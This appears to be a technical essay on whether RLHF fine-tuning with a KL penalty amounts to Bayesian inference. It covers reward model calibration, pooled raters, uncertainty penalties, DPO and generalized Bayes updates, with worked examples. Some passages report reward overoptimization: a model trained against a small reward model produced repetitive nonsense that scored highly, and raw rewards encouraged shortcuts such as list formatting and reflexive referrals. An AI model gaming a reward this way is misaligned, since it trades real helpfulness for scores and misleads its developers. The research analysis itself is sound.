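Wang and colleagues don't fully specify the observation. Their target raises the probability of a good response to the power 1/γ, where γ is the KL coefficient, and they try a range of values for γ. A power of four could represent four independent wins, but 1/γ doesn't have to be a whole number, and they don't derive it from a number of comparisons.

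They also choose the reference level on practical grounds, recommending one that the model can reach and at which the reward model's predictions are meaningful. For harmlessness, they use variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they estimate the 85th percentile of scores for the fine-tuned model's responses to each prompt, so the "reference answer" is a score rather than a particular text. When they train for both properties at once, they use lower levels, because each requirement is harder to meet when the model has to satisfy both.

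## Errors and uncertainty in the reward model

Even after a developer specifies an observation, such as a win against a reference answer, its likelihood depends on a reward model's learned scores. Suppose the model scores one response two points above another. On the Bradley–Terry scale, people should then prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 73% of the time, the true lead is one point, and training on the two-point lead counts the evidence twice. If an error stretched every lead by the same factor, it would have the same effect as a wrong β and a developer could correct it, but other errors are harder to correct.

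### How well scores predict choices

A reward model is calibrated if people prefer a response in 70% of the cases where the model predicts a 70% chance that they will, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins, compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that a predictor can get an ECE of zero by always returning the average for the dataset. With pairs in random order that average is 50%, so a reward model that gave every response the same score would have an ECE of zero even though it couldn't tell which responses people prefer.

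In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that their reward models for helpfulness were well calibrated, but those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several kinds of reward model built on Qwen3 language models. The main training data were about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset that relies on AI feedback, and the models were tested on RewardBench, a standard reward model benchmark. For base models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the expected calibration error (ECE) stayed below 0.1, or 10 percentage points. This estimate is favorable because training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data had already been excluded. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%.

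*WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE below 3% on another benchmark, RM-Bench, but only after a correction. Half of the test data was used to fit two numbers, a and b, that convert a score difference d into a probability σ(ad + b), and the other half was used to measure the error. The correction is useful to a Bayesian because a shows how much evidence one point of reward represents. If a is 0.5, each point equals half a point on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a developer who wants the effect of β = 1 on that scale can set β to 2. The developer can calculate this value without testing which β gives the best benchmark results.

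*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces relative Bradley–Terry scores with a predicted probability for each rating from 1 to 9. When the ratings were grouped into bad, normal and good, the model's expected calibration error on RewardBench was 10.6%, compared with 26.7% for the underlying Qwen2.5 model. Additional training on quality labels reduced the reward model's error to 5.2%. Korbak and colleagues' example of inoffensive texts requires something close to a calibrated probability that a response is good.

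A weak predictor must also have low average confidence to be calibrated. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a public reward model picked the human favorite in 57% of 195 pairs of coding answers and 71% of 120 pairs of mathematics answers, while a proprietary one did so in 74% and 88%. If the public model were calibrated, its average confidence in its coding picks would be only 57%, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.3 points if every pair had the same lead.

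### Rare responses with high scores

Calibration tests average over typical pairs, but training favors responses with unusually high scores. Suppose one response in 10,000 from the reference model is nonsense that the reward model scores at 7, while every other response scores 0. Random pairs almost never include the nonsense, so the mistake adds at most about 0.0002 to the ECE. Yet the optimal policy gives the nonsense 10% of the probability at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.5. A log-sigmoid reward with a reference score of 0 would limit the damage, at most doubling the odds of the nonsense at β = 1.

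In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) trained a language model for a long time against a small reward model, then asked it for an example of a company that gives back to the community. It produced a long chain of repeated phrases about ensuring quality, integrity and compliance. The small reward model scored this text at 7.1, but a much larger model that stood in for human judgment scored it at −0.9. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a score of 7.1 means that the text should beat a response scoring 0 in 99.9% of comparisons. During training, the small model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score fell sharply after a few thousand steps.

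Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty partly to limit errors in the reward model, so the regularization reading can explain why the penalty helps. Under the Bayesian reading, we can only conclude that the likelihood was wrong. A prior that gives nonsense low probability offers some protection against such an error, but Bayes' rule assumes that the likelihood is correct and has no separate term for doubt about it.

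### Raters who want different things

Even unlimited data and a perfect fit wouldn't guarantee that the score represents anyone's preferences. Developers usually pool judgments from many raters. Suppose that every rater is consistent and certain, and that 60% prefer X to Y and Y to Z, while the other 40% prefer Y to Z and Z to X. If the developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair, the data and the best Bradley–Terry fit are as follows.

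| | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Y | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | | 20% | 0 |

The fit ranks Y first, although most raters put X first. It also predicts that Y beats X 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). When the data combine judgments from raters whose aims the reward model can't observe, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count. This voting rule orders candidates by how often they beat the alternatives on average, so Y comes first because nobody ranks it last.

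A defender of the Bayesian reading could use the Borda count itself as the likelihood. The averages of 60%, 70% and 20% are the probabilities that a randomly chosen rater prefers each response to a randomly chosen alternative. Someone could observe that event, so the logarithm of its probability would be a legitimate reward at β = 1. The usual reward model puts the responses in the same order but doesn't provide these probabilities. Its exp(r) is 4.7 times as large for Y as for Z, while the Borda average is 3.5 times as large. With either reward, the posterior describes responses that would satisfy a random member of the pool, which may be a poor guide to what a particular user wants.

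Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a similar error can occur when raters share aims but have limited attention. Votes can split nearly evenly because two responses are about equally good or because the difference between them is hard to notice, and a Bradley–Terry fit treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Suppose X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, but only the difference between Y and Z is easy to see. Raters might prefer X to Y 52% of the time, X to Z 55% and Y to Z 90%. The majority is right about each pair, but with equally many comparisons of each pair, the fit ranks Y first. More votes of the same kind would make the reward estimates more precise but would not correct the ranking.

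If any set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the data, X's lead over Z must equal X's lead over Y plus Y's lead over Z. Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different language models, and found discrepancies too large to be sampling noise. So no single score per language model could reproduce the votes exactly. These scores rate language models rather than single responses, but reward models for single responses rest on the same assumption.

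### Unanimous raters

Agreement among raters causes a different problem. If everyone prefers y to y', the Bradley–Terry fit keeps improving as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, so no finite gap is best. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2023) shows that the KL penalty constrains the policy less as preferences approach certainty. In the limit, π* gives y' no probability, whatever the value of β.

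Suppose the reference model gives y' 99% and y only 1%. At β = 1, a gap of 5 points raises the share of y to 60%, and a gap of 10 raises it to 99.6%. Multiplying β by ten leaves these shares unchanged if the gap also grows tenfold. In the Bayesian reading, the likelihood ratio has become infinite and overrides any prior that gives y some probability. That would be correct if we knew the observation was impossible under y', but raters who unanimously prefer one good answer to another haven't shown that the second is impossible to approve.

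Small datasets can also exaggerate reward gaps. If people prefer y 80% of the time, three independent comparisons will all favor y with probability 0.51, and the best fit is then an infinite gap. In practice, reward models share parameters across many responses, and developers limit their training, so scores stay finite. But the size of the largest gaps then depends partly on when the developers stopped training, which isn't evidence about the responses.

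Bayesian inference about the preference itself would avoid this. Someone who starts by treating every probability of y winning, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible, and then sees y win all three comparisons, should give y an 80% chance of winning the next one. That implies a reward gap of 1.4 points rather than an infinite one. This is an ordinary Bayesian update in which the votes are the evidence and the unknown quantity is how people choose.

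### Evidence about the reward function

The comparisons that developers collect are evidence about reward functions. Combining them with a prior over those functions gives a posterior, and nobody disputes that this step can be Bayesian inference. Standard RLHF discards the uncertainty about the reward by keeping only the best-fitting reward function, which it then uses as though it were evidence about responses.

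*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* uses a simple decision problem to show how much this can hurt performance. An agent chooses repeatedly among many actions. Action 1 always earns 1 point. Action 2 either always earns 2 points or always earns −2, and the agent doesn't know which. All the other actions earn slightly less than 1. A sensible agent with enough rounds left tries action 2 once. If the action earns 2, the agent keeps choosing it, and if it earns −2, the agent chooses action 1 from then on. In the worst case, the agent earns 3 points less than one that knew the answer from the start, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

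Levine's framework, as the paper presents it, chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their expected reward. Suppose there are 100 actions. Action 1 earns 1, action 2 is equally likely to earn 2 or −2, and the other 98 each earn 0.9. Action 2 has a 50% chance of being the best action, but its expected reward is 0, so the agent picks it only 0.4% of the time, or about once every 245 attempts on average. The other 98 actions receive 98% of the probability, although none of them can be the best. Multiplying the rewards by five before taking the exponential reduces action 2's share to 0.01%.

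Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, uses that true probability. Before each choice, the agent draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs and takes the best action in it. Here it would try action 2 half the time until it learned the answer. Its expected loss is 2 points, compared with 1.5 for the sensible agent, and its worst-case loss equals the 3-point limit.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* extends the argument to sequences of actions. An agent walks along a chain of states, losing a tiny amount of reward with each step, and can leave at any point. The last state gives either 1 point or −1, with equal probability. An agent that exponentiates expected rewards is about equally likely to continue or leave at each state. With 20 states, it must continue 19 times in a row to reach the last one, which takes about 520,000 attempts on average.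 Thompson sampling takes two, because it makes one guess about the last state's reward and acts on it for the whole attempt.

To fix this, the paper proposes calculating the probability that the best policy would reach a given state and take a given action there. An agent partway along the chain should assume that walking there was right, since leaving halfway is never the best plan. The exact probability is generally too hard to compute, so the paper introduces an approximation called VAPOR. It is based on the idea that learning an action is optimal should raise our estimate of its reward. If the uncertainty about the reward is roughly Gaussian, with standard deviation s, and the action is optimal with probability p, the estimate rises by at most s√(−2 log p). For s = 1 and p = 0.5, the limit is 1.18 points. VAPOR adds bonuses of this size to expected rewards and reaches the end of the chain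 on its first attempt.

Giving each of a language model's responses its true probability of being best would produce a distribution that is Bayesian in a way π* is not. It would be spread out where the comparisons leave the best response uncertain, and it would narrow as more comparisons were collected. At a fixed β, π* stays just as spread out even when the reward is known exactly. The objection doesn't show that RLHF needs more exploration, though, because the agents in these problems receive the true reward of every action they try, whereas a language model in training usually receives only scores from a fixed reward model. Trying an uncertain response provides no new information about what people think unless the developers then ask them.

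### A bonus or a penalty

A Bayesian can respond to uncertainty about the reward function by averaging over all the plausible ones, but the result depends on the likelihood. Suppose the reference model considers two responses equally probable, and both have an expected reward of 1. The first has a reward of 1 for certain, while the second has a reward of −2 or 4 with equal chance.

| Quantity used as the weight | Certain response | Uncertain response |
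|---|---|---|
| exp of the average reward | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| average of exp(r) | 2.7 | 27.4 |
| average of σ(r), one win against an answer scoring 0 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| average of σ(r)⁴, four such wins | 0.29 | 0.47 |

If one response has a certain reward of 1 and another is equally likely to have a reward of 4 or −2, their average rewards are equal. Averaging exp(r) favors the uncertain response by about ten to one, because the exponential grows so quickly that the chance of a 4 outweighs the chance of a −2. Averaging the probability of one win favors the certain response, but averaging the probability of four wins in a row favors the uncertain one, because a response with a reward of 4 is much more likely to win every time. So a developer can't say whether Bayes' rule favors or disfavors uncertain responses without specifying the observation.

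Using the raw reward with a small β gives uncertain rewards a very large bonus. If our belief about a reward is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, averaging exp(r/β) over that belief has the same effect as a known reward of m + v/(2β). The bonus is the v/(2β) term, so at β = 0.02, a variance of 1 adds 25 points.

This bonus also comes from a flawed inference. Conditioning on the optimality variable O updates beliefs about the reward function as well as the response. In the example with exp(r), the probability that the uncertain response is worth 4 rises from 50% to 95%, although no rater has said anything new. Taking success as given makes a favorable reward function more probable, much as Levine's agents assumed that their environment would behave favorably. We can avoid this by calculating the optimum separately for each reward function and then averaging the results. The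 certain response gets 95% of the probability if the other is worth −2 and 5% if it is worth 4, for an average of 50%. Sampling responses until the actual raters approve one gives the same average if their approval rates are proportional to exp(r).

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, reward uncertainty on purpose. They add a second yes-or-no variable, representing whether the agent is uncertain, to Levine's construction. The resulting reward is

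(1 − p) × estimated reward + p × uncertainty,

where p grows with the uncertainty. An unreliable estimate therefore counts for less, and the chance to learn counts for more. Their method explores efficiently in theory and in simulated tasks, which weren't about language models. But the bonus follows from their decision to exponentiate the uncertainty in the same way as the reward. As with O, the designer has chosen what the variable should favor.

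### What Bayesian reward models achieved

Language model researchers who estimate uncertainty about the reward often use it as a penalty. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on a larger reward model's judgments, as Gao and colleagues had done. They then used a Laplace approximation, which finds the best-fitting parameters and places a bell curve around them, wider in directions that the data constrain less. To keep this manageable, they applied it only to a small set of adjustable weights. This gave each response an estimated reward and a variance, which was meant to be larger for responses unlike those in the training data.

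One method subtracts k times either the variance or the standard deviation of the reward estimate from each reward before choosing the best of n responses. With the ordinary reward model, true quality began to fall when n became large. The uncertainty penalty reduced this overoptimization. The two versions performed similarly. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better overall, and it worked better when k was large. An ensemble, which averages several separately trained reward models, also did significantly better than a single model. These results are for best-of-n sampling, so they don't show how well the method would work in reinforcement learning.

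The posterior over reward functions in this experiment is fully Bayesian, with a prior, data and a likelihood, but the variance penalty isn't part of it. For a response whose reward has posterior mean m and variance v, the penalty uses m − kv, while averaging exp(r/β) would use m + v/(2β). Uncertainty therefore lowers a response's score under the penalty but would raise it under averaging. A developer can justify the penalty as caution, since nobody will check the chosen responses before users see them and an optimizer tends to find the reward model's mistakes. That is a sound reason, but it concerns the consequences of error, and k is another coefficient to tune.

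Later work improved the estimates of uncertainty more than it tested their use in training. *RewardUQ* compares ensembles, a Bayesian method that applies the Laplace approximation only to the final layer, and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Bayesian method scored highest in most settings, but an ensemble scored higher on UltraFeedback. The size of the base model and whether it had already been trained to judge responses mattered more than the choice of method. The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning by design, so it can't show whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares the calibration of five methods in simulated control tasks and reports the lowest errors for PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC.

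Uncertainty estimates can also help developers decide which comparisons to collect next. A bonus for uncertainty makes sense here, because raters will judge the uncertain response and the reward model will improve. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses new judgments more directly, by updating a posterior over the reward from a few examples supplied with the prompt. If the examples came from one user, such a model might avoid some of the problems with pooling raters, because it could learn which raters that user resembles.

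## Whether every change to a model can be called a posterior

When a reward model is wrong, a defender of the Bayesian reading can reply that training found the right posterior for the wrong likelihood. That reply is always available, because someone can write down a likelihood that makes the result of any training on a language model an exact posterior.

### A reward for any outcome

Let π be any model that gives nonzero probability to the same responses as the reference model π0, and define the reward

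r(y) = β log(π(y)/π0(y)).

Then

π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) = π0(y) · π(y)/π0(y) = π(y).

These products already add up to one, so Z = 1 and the optimum for this reward is π itself. Dividing every ratio π(y)/π0(y) by the largest one gives numbers between zero and one, which can serve as the probabilities of an event. (A largest ratio always exists if developers limit the length of responses, because the number of possible responses is then finite.)

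Suppose a disk error damages the model in our example, so that it answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The damaged model's distribution is the exact posterior for an event with likelihoods 1, 0.18 and 0.13 given A, B and C, although nobody has observed or judged anything.

The same freedom can allow a Bayesian to count a training run that missed its target as a success. In an earlier example, training with β = 1 stopped at probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and on the Bayesian reading the model had become overconfident. But those probabilities are exactly the optimum for β = 0.56, so a Bayesian who may choose β afterwards can call the same model perfectly calibrated.

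Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, puts this identity to work. They substitute β log(π(y)/π0(y)) for the reward in the Bradley–Terry model, so that people prefer y to y' with probability

σ(β log(π(y)/π0(y)) − β log(π(y')/π0(y'))).

The unknown constant β log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Developers can then adjust π directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, without fitting a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality, because every reward function equals one of this form up to a constant for each prompt. In tests judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature.

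DPO does use a likelihood, but it is the likelihood of human choices given a whole model π, not given a response. The identity is useful in DPO because it holds for every π, which is also why it can't be evidence that any particular π arose by inference.

*From r to Q* (2024) extends the correspondence to single tokens by proving that reward functions match one to one with optimal Q-functions, which give the value of choosing each token next. The proof works backwards from the end of the text and relies on a growing text never returning to an earlier state. It follows that any language model is optimal "under some reward", as *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) states.

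Korbak and colleagues make a stronger claim than that some reward would make the fine-tuned model a posterior. In RLHF, developers fix the reward before fine-tuning, which rules out most outcomes. Even with β left free, the log-ratios of π to π0 must rise in proportion to the rewards. The damaged model fails this test because its log-ratios fall from A to C while the rewards rise. However, the regularization reading uses the same reward and has the same optimum, so it rules out the same outcomes. The word "posterior" therefore adds something only if the likelihood comes from a source other than the reward the developer happened to choose.

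Psychologists have had a similar dispute about models that describe people as if they were Bayesian reasoners. Jones and Love (2011) objected that many such models drew too little on psychological mechanisms or measurements of people's environments. Bowers and Davis (2012) argued that modelers could adjust the prior, the likelihood and the goals until almost any behavior looked optimal. Griffiths and colleagues (2012) replied that Bayesian inference is a framework for building models, and that experiments test the specific models. In RLHF, "fine-tuning is Bayesian inference" is likewise a framework, within which a specific model, such as "this run conditions on four wins against answer B", could turn out to be false.

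### One joint distribution

As Pedro Ortega argues in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, a KL-regularized optimum is literally a posterior only if one joint distribution over responses and signals yields both the reference model and the optimum. For the signal O = 1, r(y)/β then has to equal the pointwise mutual information,

i(y; O = 1) = log [p(y, O = 1) / (p(y) p(O = 1))],

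up to a constant for each prompt. This compares how often the response and the signal occur together with how often they would if they were independent. We can calculate it in two ways: as the log-ratio of p(y | O = 1) to p(y), or as the log-ratio of p(O = 1 | y) to p(O = 1). For A, B and C, with rewards of −2, −1 and 0 and β = 1, both give the same result.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the response before the signal | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
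| Probability of the response after O = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Probability of O = 1 before seeing the response | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Probability of O = 1 after seeing the response | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Ratio of after to before, in both cases | 0.46 | 1.26 | 3.43 |
| Pointwise mutual information | −0.77 | 0.23 | 1.23 |

Ortega adds that the value of a state of knowledge should depend only on what is known, not on the order in which someone learned it. This requirement links two updates that developers normally never consider together. If learning that raters approved makes response C 3.43 times as probable, then learning that the response is C must make approval 3.43 times as probable. A developer may still choose any rewards for the update they care about, but the choice constrains how raters would have to behave.

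The requirement also restricts what a reward can mean. In the standard theory of rational choice, people's preferences are independent of their beliefs, so a developer may reward short answers simply because they cost less to generate. Under Ortega's conditions, the reward must equal the strength of some evidence. A preference for short answers meets them only if the developer can name a signal that short answers make more likely by the right amount.

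With only one signal, someone could still invent an event that fits. The bottom row of the table is also the reward that DPO's formula assigns to the optimum at β = 1, and the formula assigns such a reward to every model. The conditions become restrictive when two or more signals must share a joint distribution.

Suppose that a helpfulness rater and a safety rater each approve B half the time and C half the time. Their verdicts on B are independent, but on C they always agree. Both raters therefore approve B 25% of the time and C 50% of the time, so conditioning on two approvals should double the odds of C against B. At the ideal optimum, training on the helpfulness reward and then the safety reward leaves those odds unchanged, because each reward is log 0.5 for both B and C. Reversing the order gives the same wrong result, though real training may deviate from this. The correct second reward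 depends on the first verdict. Once the helpfulness rater has approved, the safety rater approves B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 1.

### The posterior for failure

A yes-or-no event has a second outcome, and its posterior belongs to the same joint distribution. Before the verdict arrives, the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each verdict is, must average back to the prior:

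p(O = 1) p(y | O = 1) + p(O = 0) p(y | O = 0) = π0(y).

If this failed, a person could predict which way their own beliefs would move before seeing any evidence, and should already have moved them.

In the example, the likelihoods of O = 0 are 0.86, 0.63 and 0, so the posterior for O = 0 is 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Averaging the two posteriors, with weights of 0.71 for O = 0 and 0.29 for O = 1, gives back the prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We can now reduce all three likelihoods of O = 1 by a common factor.

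| Likelihoods of O = 1 for A, B and C | Overall probability of O = 1 | Posterior for O = 1 | Posterior for O = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14, 0.37, 1 | 29% | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.73, 0.27, 0 |
| 0.07, 0.18, 0.5 | 15% | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.65, 0.29, 0.06 |
| 0.014, 0.037, 0.1 | 2.9% | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.61, 0.30, 0.09 |

All three events lead to the same trained model, but failure means something different in each. In the top row, it proves that the response wasn't C. In the bottom row, it barely changes the probabilities, because success was rare. The reward is the same in every row up to a constant, so it doesn't determine the event.

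The models trained on r and −r can't be the posteriors for success and failure of the same event, because no weighted average of them gives back the reference model. At β = 1, training on −r gives an optimum of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02 for A, B and C. To restore A's reference probability of 0.6, the model trained on r would need a weight of 0.42, but to restore C's 0.1 it would need 0.25.

*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) gives a general test that explains why. The test sums the exponentiated scores over every possible observation, separately for each hypothesis. The scores can be log-likelihoods only if the total is finite and the same for every hypothesis. Scores of r for success and −r for failure fail the test, because the totals for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are 2, 3.1 and 7.5. The log-sigmoid reward of Wang and colleagues passes, because the probabilities of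 winning and losing against a reference answer always add up to one. With B as the reference answer, the three answers have probabilities of 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19 after a win, and 0.71, 0.24 and 0.04 after a loss. Weighting these by the probabilities of a win and a loss, 38% and 62%, restores the reference model.

A developer who says that training conditions the model on an event should be able to say what the model would look like if the event had not occurred. This is easy when the event is a win against a fixed answer, but with a raw reward the developer has to make something up.

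### Updating by a loss instead of a likelihood

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) argue in *A general framework for updating belief distributions* that people can rationally update beliefs without a likelihood. This is a respectable position between literal Bayesian inference and mere regularization. Suppose a statistician wants to know the median household electricity bill. Bayes' rule requires a model of how bills of every size arise, although the statistician cares about only one number. Bissiri and colleagues instead use the loss |θ − x|, whose average over all bills x is smallest when θ is the median. After seeing a bill x, the statistician multiplies the prior for each θ by exp(−w|θ − x|), where w > 0 sets the weight of the data, and rescales the result so that it integrates to 1.

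In general, for a loss l(θ, x), the rule is

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) exp(−w l(θ, x)).

If the loss is the negative of the reward and w is 1/β, this update has exactly the form of π*. Fan means this kind of update when he calls the RLHF optimum a generalized Bayes update.

The exponential form follows from requiring updates to be coherent, which means that updating on one piece of information and then another must give the same result as updating on both at once, with their losses added. Bissiri and Walker (2018), in *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information*, prove this for any finite set of outcomes. They also assume that a larger loss lowers an outcome's probability, that a constant loss changes nothing, and that an outcome with infinite loss is excluded from the calculation.

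Three outcomes are enough to see how the proof works. The odds of A against C always equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C, and this must remain true after the update. It follows that the update can only multiply the odds between two outcomes by some factor f, which depends on the difference in their losses. When two independent pieces of information arrive, the losses add and the factors multiply, so

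f(l₁ + l₂) = f(l₁) f(l₂).

The only decreasing functions with this property are f(l) = exp(−wl).

Bissiri and colleagues also derive the same rule in a second way. They minimize the expected loss plus a penalty for departing from the prior, and show that coherence requires the penalty to be the KL divergence. This gives the reason Korbak and colleagues wanted for using this penalty in RLHF rather than another, without an optimality variable or any other invented event. A developer who wants training on helpfulness and then on brevity to give the same result as training on the sum of the two rewards therefore has a reason to choose KL.

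Updating with an exponentiated loss can also handle information that no probability model covers. In Bissiri and Walker's example, a bookmaker has set the odds for a race between six horses when it starts to rain. Bayes' rule would require the probability of rain given that each horse wins, which is odd to estimate before the race has taken place. The bookmaker can instead assign a larger loss to horses that run badly on wet ground. Bissiri and Walker say that the exponentiated loss is a likelihood only if the information belongs to a known set of possible observations. A reward model's score is like the rain in this respect, because nobody has listed the alternative observations and their probabilities.

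### Whether a response can be the unknown

Generalized Bayes drops the likelihood but keeps an unknown quantity with a true value, such as the median electricity bill or which of the six horses will win. A request for a poem about rain has no true answer, so there is no such quantity to infer.

The nearest substitute is the response that people would rate most highly on average, which is a fact about the world and minimizes an expected loss just as the median does. Each rater's judgment then counts as one observation. But π0 describes what people write, not which response they would like best. The distribution would also narrow as judgments came in. If raters give A, B and C average rewards of 0, 1 and 2, then with w = 1 two raters would typically move the probabilities to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, and five would move C to 0.98. With enough raters the model would always answer C, which is distribution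 collapse even though it is sensible to believe that C is the best response.

Alternatively, in line with Hubinger and colleagues' picture of a predictor, the unknown could be the next text in an imagined document whose author writes the kind of thing raters like. The reward then works like the rain, as information that makes some continuations more likely without specifying how likely the information itself was. This is the better case for the transfer, but nobody ever finds out what the imagined author wrote. A developer with the wrong β therefore isn't corrected by results, as a bookmaker who adjusts too much for rain is by losing money over many races.

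### A belief or a rule for choosing

McAlinn and Takanashi interpret loss-based updates differently, by distinguishing belief posteriors from decision posteriors. A belief posterior is a conditional belief derived from a joint probability model, while a decision posterior is a randomized rule for choosing an action after seeing the data. They prove that a loss-based update is a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise, they say, the result is a decision posterior and the "prior" is a baseline rule, such as a default behavior.

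This suits language models well, because a response is something the model does. It also sharpens the objection that critics raised when Korbak presented the Bayesian reading online. Since expected reward alone favors collapse, anyone who prefers a spread-out policy must care about the distribution itself, such as how far it departs from the baseline. McAlinn and Takanashi treat that as a legitimate preference, but it is not a conclusion from evidence.

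They derive the KL penalty from a condition on independent problems. Suppose a response answers two unrelated questions, the reference model answers them independently, and the rewards for the two answers add. The penalty then shouldn't make one answer depend on the other. Within a broad family of divergences, only KL satisfies this condition. They say coherence no longer singles out KL when a constraint on the whole output or a loss based on rankings prevents the problem from being split up this way. Many judgments of a whole response can't be split up either, since a factual error in one paragraph can ruin an otherwise good answer.

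On this account, the KL-regularized optimum is coherent and the penalty has a principled form. But the reference model is a default and β reflects a preference, so this account is very close to the regularization reading.

Bissiri and colleagues would object to treating their update as a decision rather than a belief. They maintain that it is a valid representation of subjective uncertainty and not a pseudo-posterior. In the closing discussion of an earlier preprint, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) call it "more fundamental" to identify quantities of interest through losses than through probability models. They have a good case for a median, because the statistician is uncertain about its value, but a much weaker one for a response that the developer is free to choose.

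### The unsettled learning rate

Even where generalized Bayes applies, its axioms do not determine the weight w on the loss. Statisticians often call w the learning rate, and in RLHF it corresponds to 1/β. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the probability model fixes w at one. Otherwise someone has to choose it. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) warns that the posterior keeps its probabilistic meaning only if w is calibrated against the prior.

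Bissiri and colleagues suggest several methods for choosing the weight w but endorse none. One method chooses w so that the weighted expected loss from the data equals the expected loss from the prior. They define the prior loss of a value as the log-probability of the most probable value minus its own log-probability. For squared error with a normal prior, this method gives the same weight as Bayes' rule with normally distributed data. For A, B and C, with losses of 2, 1 and 0, it gives w = 0.26, or β = 3.9, and a posterior of 0.52, 0.34 and 0.14. For a uniform reference model it would give a weight of zero, and they advise against using it there.

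Their other suggestions are harder to apply to language models. A statistician can ask how many observations the prior is worth, or choose w so that posterior intervals match the confidence intervals from repeated sampling. Both methods assume repeated observations of a fixed quantity. It is unclear how many human ratings a base model's probability for a poem should be worth, or what a confidence interval for a poem would be.

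McAlinn and Takanashi ask anyone who uses a loss-based update to report how they chose the learning rate and what property they wanted it to secure, such as accurate coverage or robustness to a faulty model. A developer who picks β for its benchmark scores can answer both questions, but the property is performance, and readers can't learn from the answer how strongly the evidence supported one response over another.

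## What the Bayesian reading predicts about how to train

The Bayesian reading leaves β open, but it still has implications for how to train. Under this reading, developers should use the log-probability of a definite event as the reward and add such log-probabilities when there are several goals. They should also try any algorithm that can approximate the posterior, and keep the KL penalty in its usual form. If this advice works, its success supports the Bayesian reading only where seeing the penalty as a restraint would have given developers no reason to do the same.

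### Rewarding the probability of a win

Wang and colleagues compared their transformed reward, the log-probability that a response beats a reference answer, with the raw Bradley–Terry score. They used Anthropic's human comparisons, 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, with part of each set for fitting the reward model and the rest for reinforcement learning. The reward models were small T5-base models with 220 million parameters, and the language model was PaLM-2-XXS, already fine-tuned on the preferred answers in the helpfulness data. They trained the language model with PPO at six to eight KL coefficients for each reward. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, which they found long enough to converge, so the optimum should matter more here than in runs that stop early.

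Two other models judged the answers: T5-XXL, a much larger reward model, and a medium-sized PaLM 2. For helpfulness, an answer won if T5-XXL scored it above the 85th percentile of the fine-tuned model's own answers. For harmlessness, the threshold was the 95th percentile. PaLM 2 compared an answer from before reinforcement learning with one from after it, in both orders, and picked the better one. At every KL distance and under both judges, the transformed reward led to a higher win rate than the raw reward. The PaLM 2 result is a useful check because T5-XXL was fitted to the same human comparisons as the reward model used in training and may share some of its errors.

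The raw reward also led the model to rely more on two shortcuts. It often formatted helpful answers as lists, and it often told users with sensitive questions to see a therapist, lawyer or other professional. The transformed reward substantially reduced both. When Wang and colleagues compared models at about the same KL distance, the transformed reward had produced fewer answers with very high scores and fewer with very low ones.

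These results fit the Bayesian derivation, but Wang and colleagues also give an explanation that doesn't need it. People gain little when an answer that is already good gets slightly better, and the raw score doesn't reflect this. The slope of log σ(r − r_ref) is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), which is the probability that the response loses to the reference answer. This slope is about 0.88 for a response two points below the reference, 0.5 for one level with it, 0.12 for one two points above it and 0.007 for one five points above it. Training therefore concentrates on the prompts where the model is doing badly, and gains little from pushing scores into the range where the reward model is least reliable. Both effects are good reasons to use log σ(r − r_ref) even for someone who thinks of the KL penalty as a restraint.

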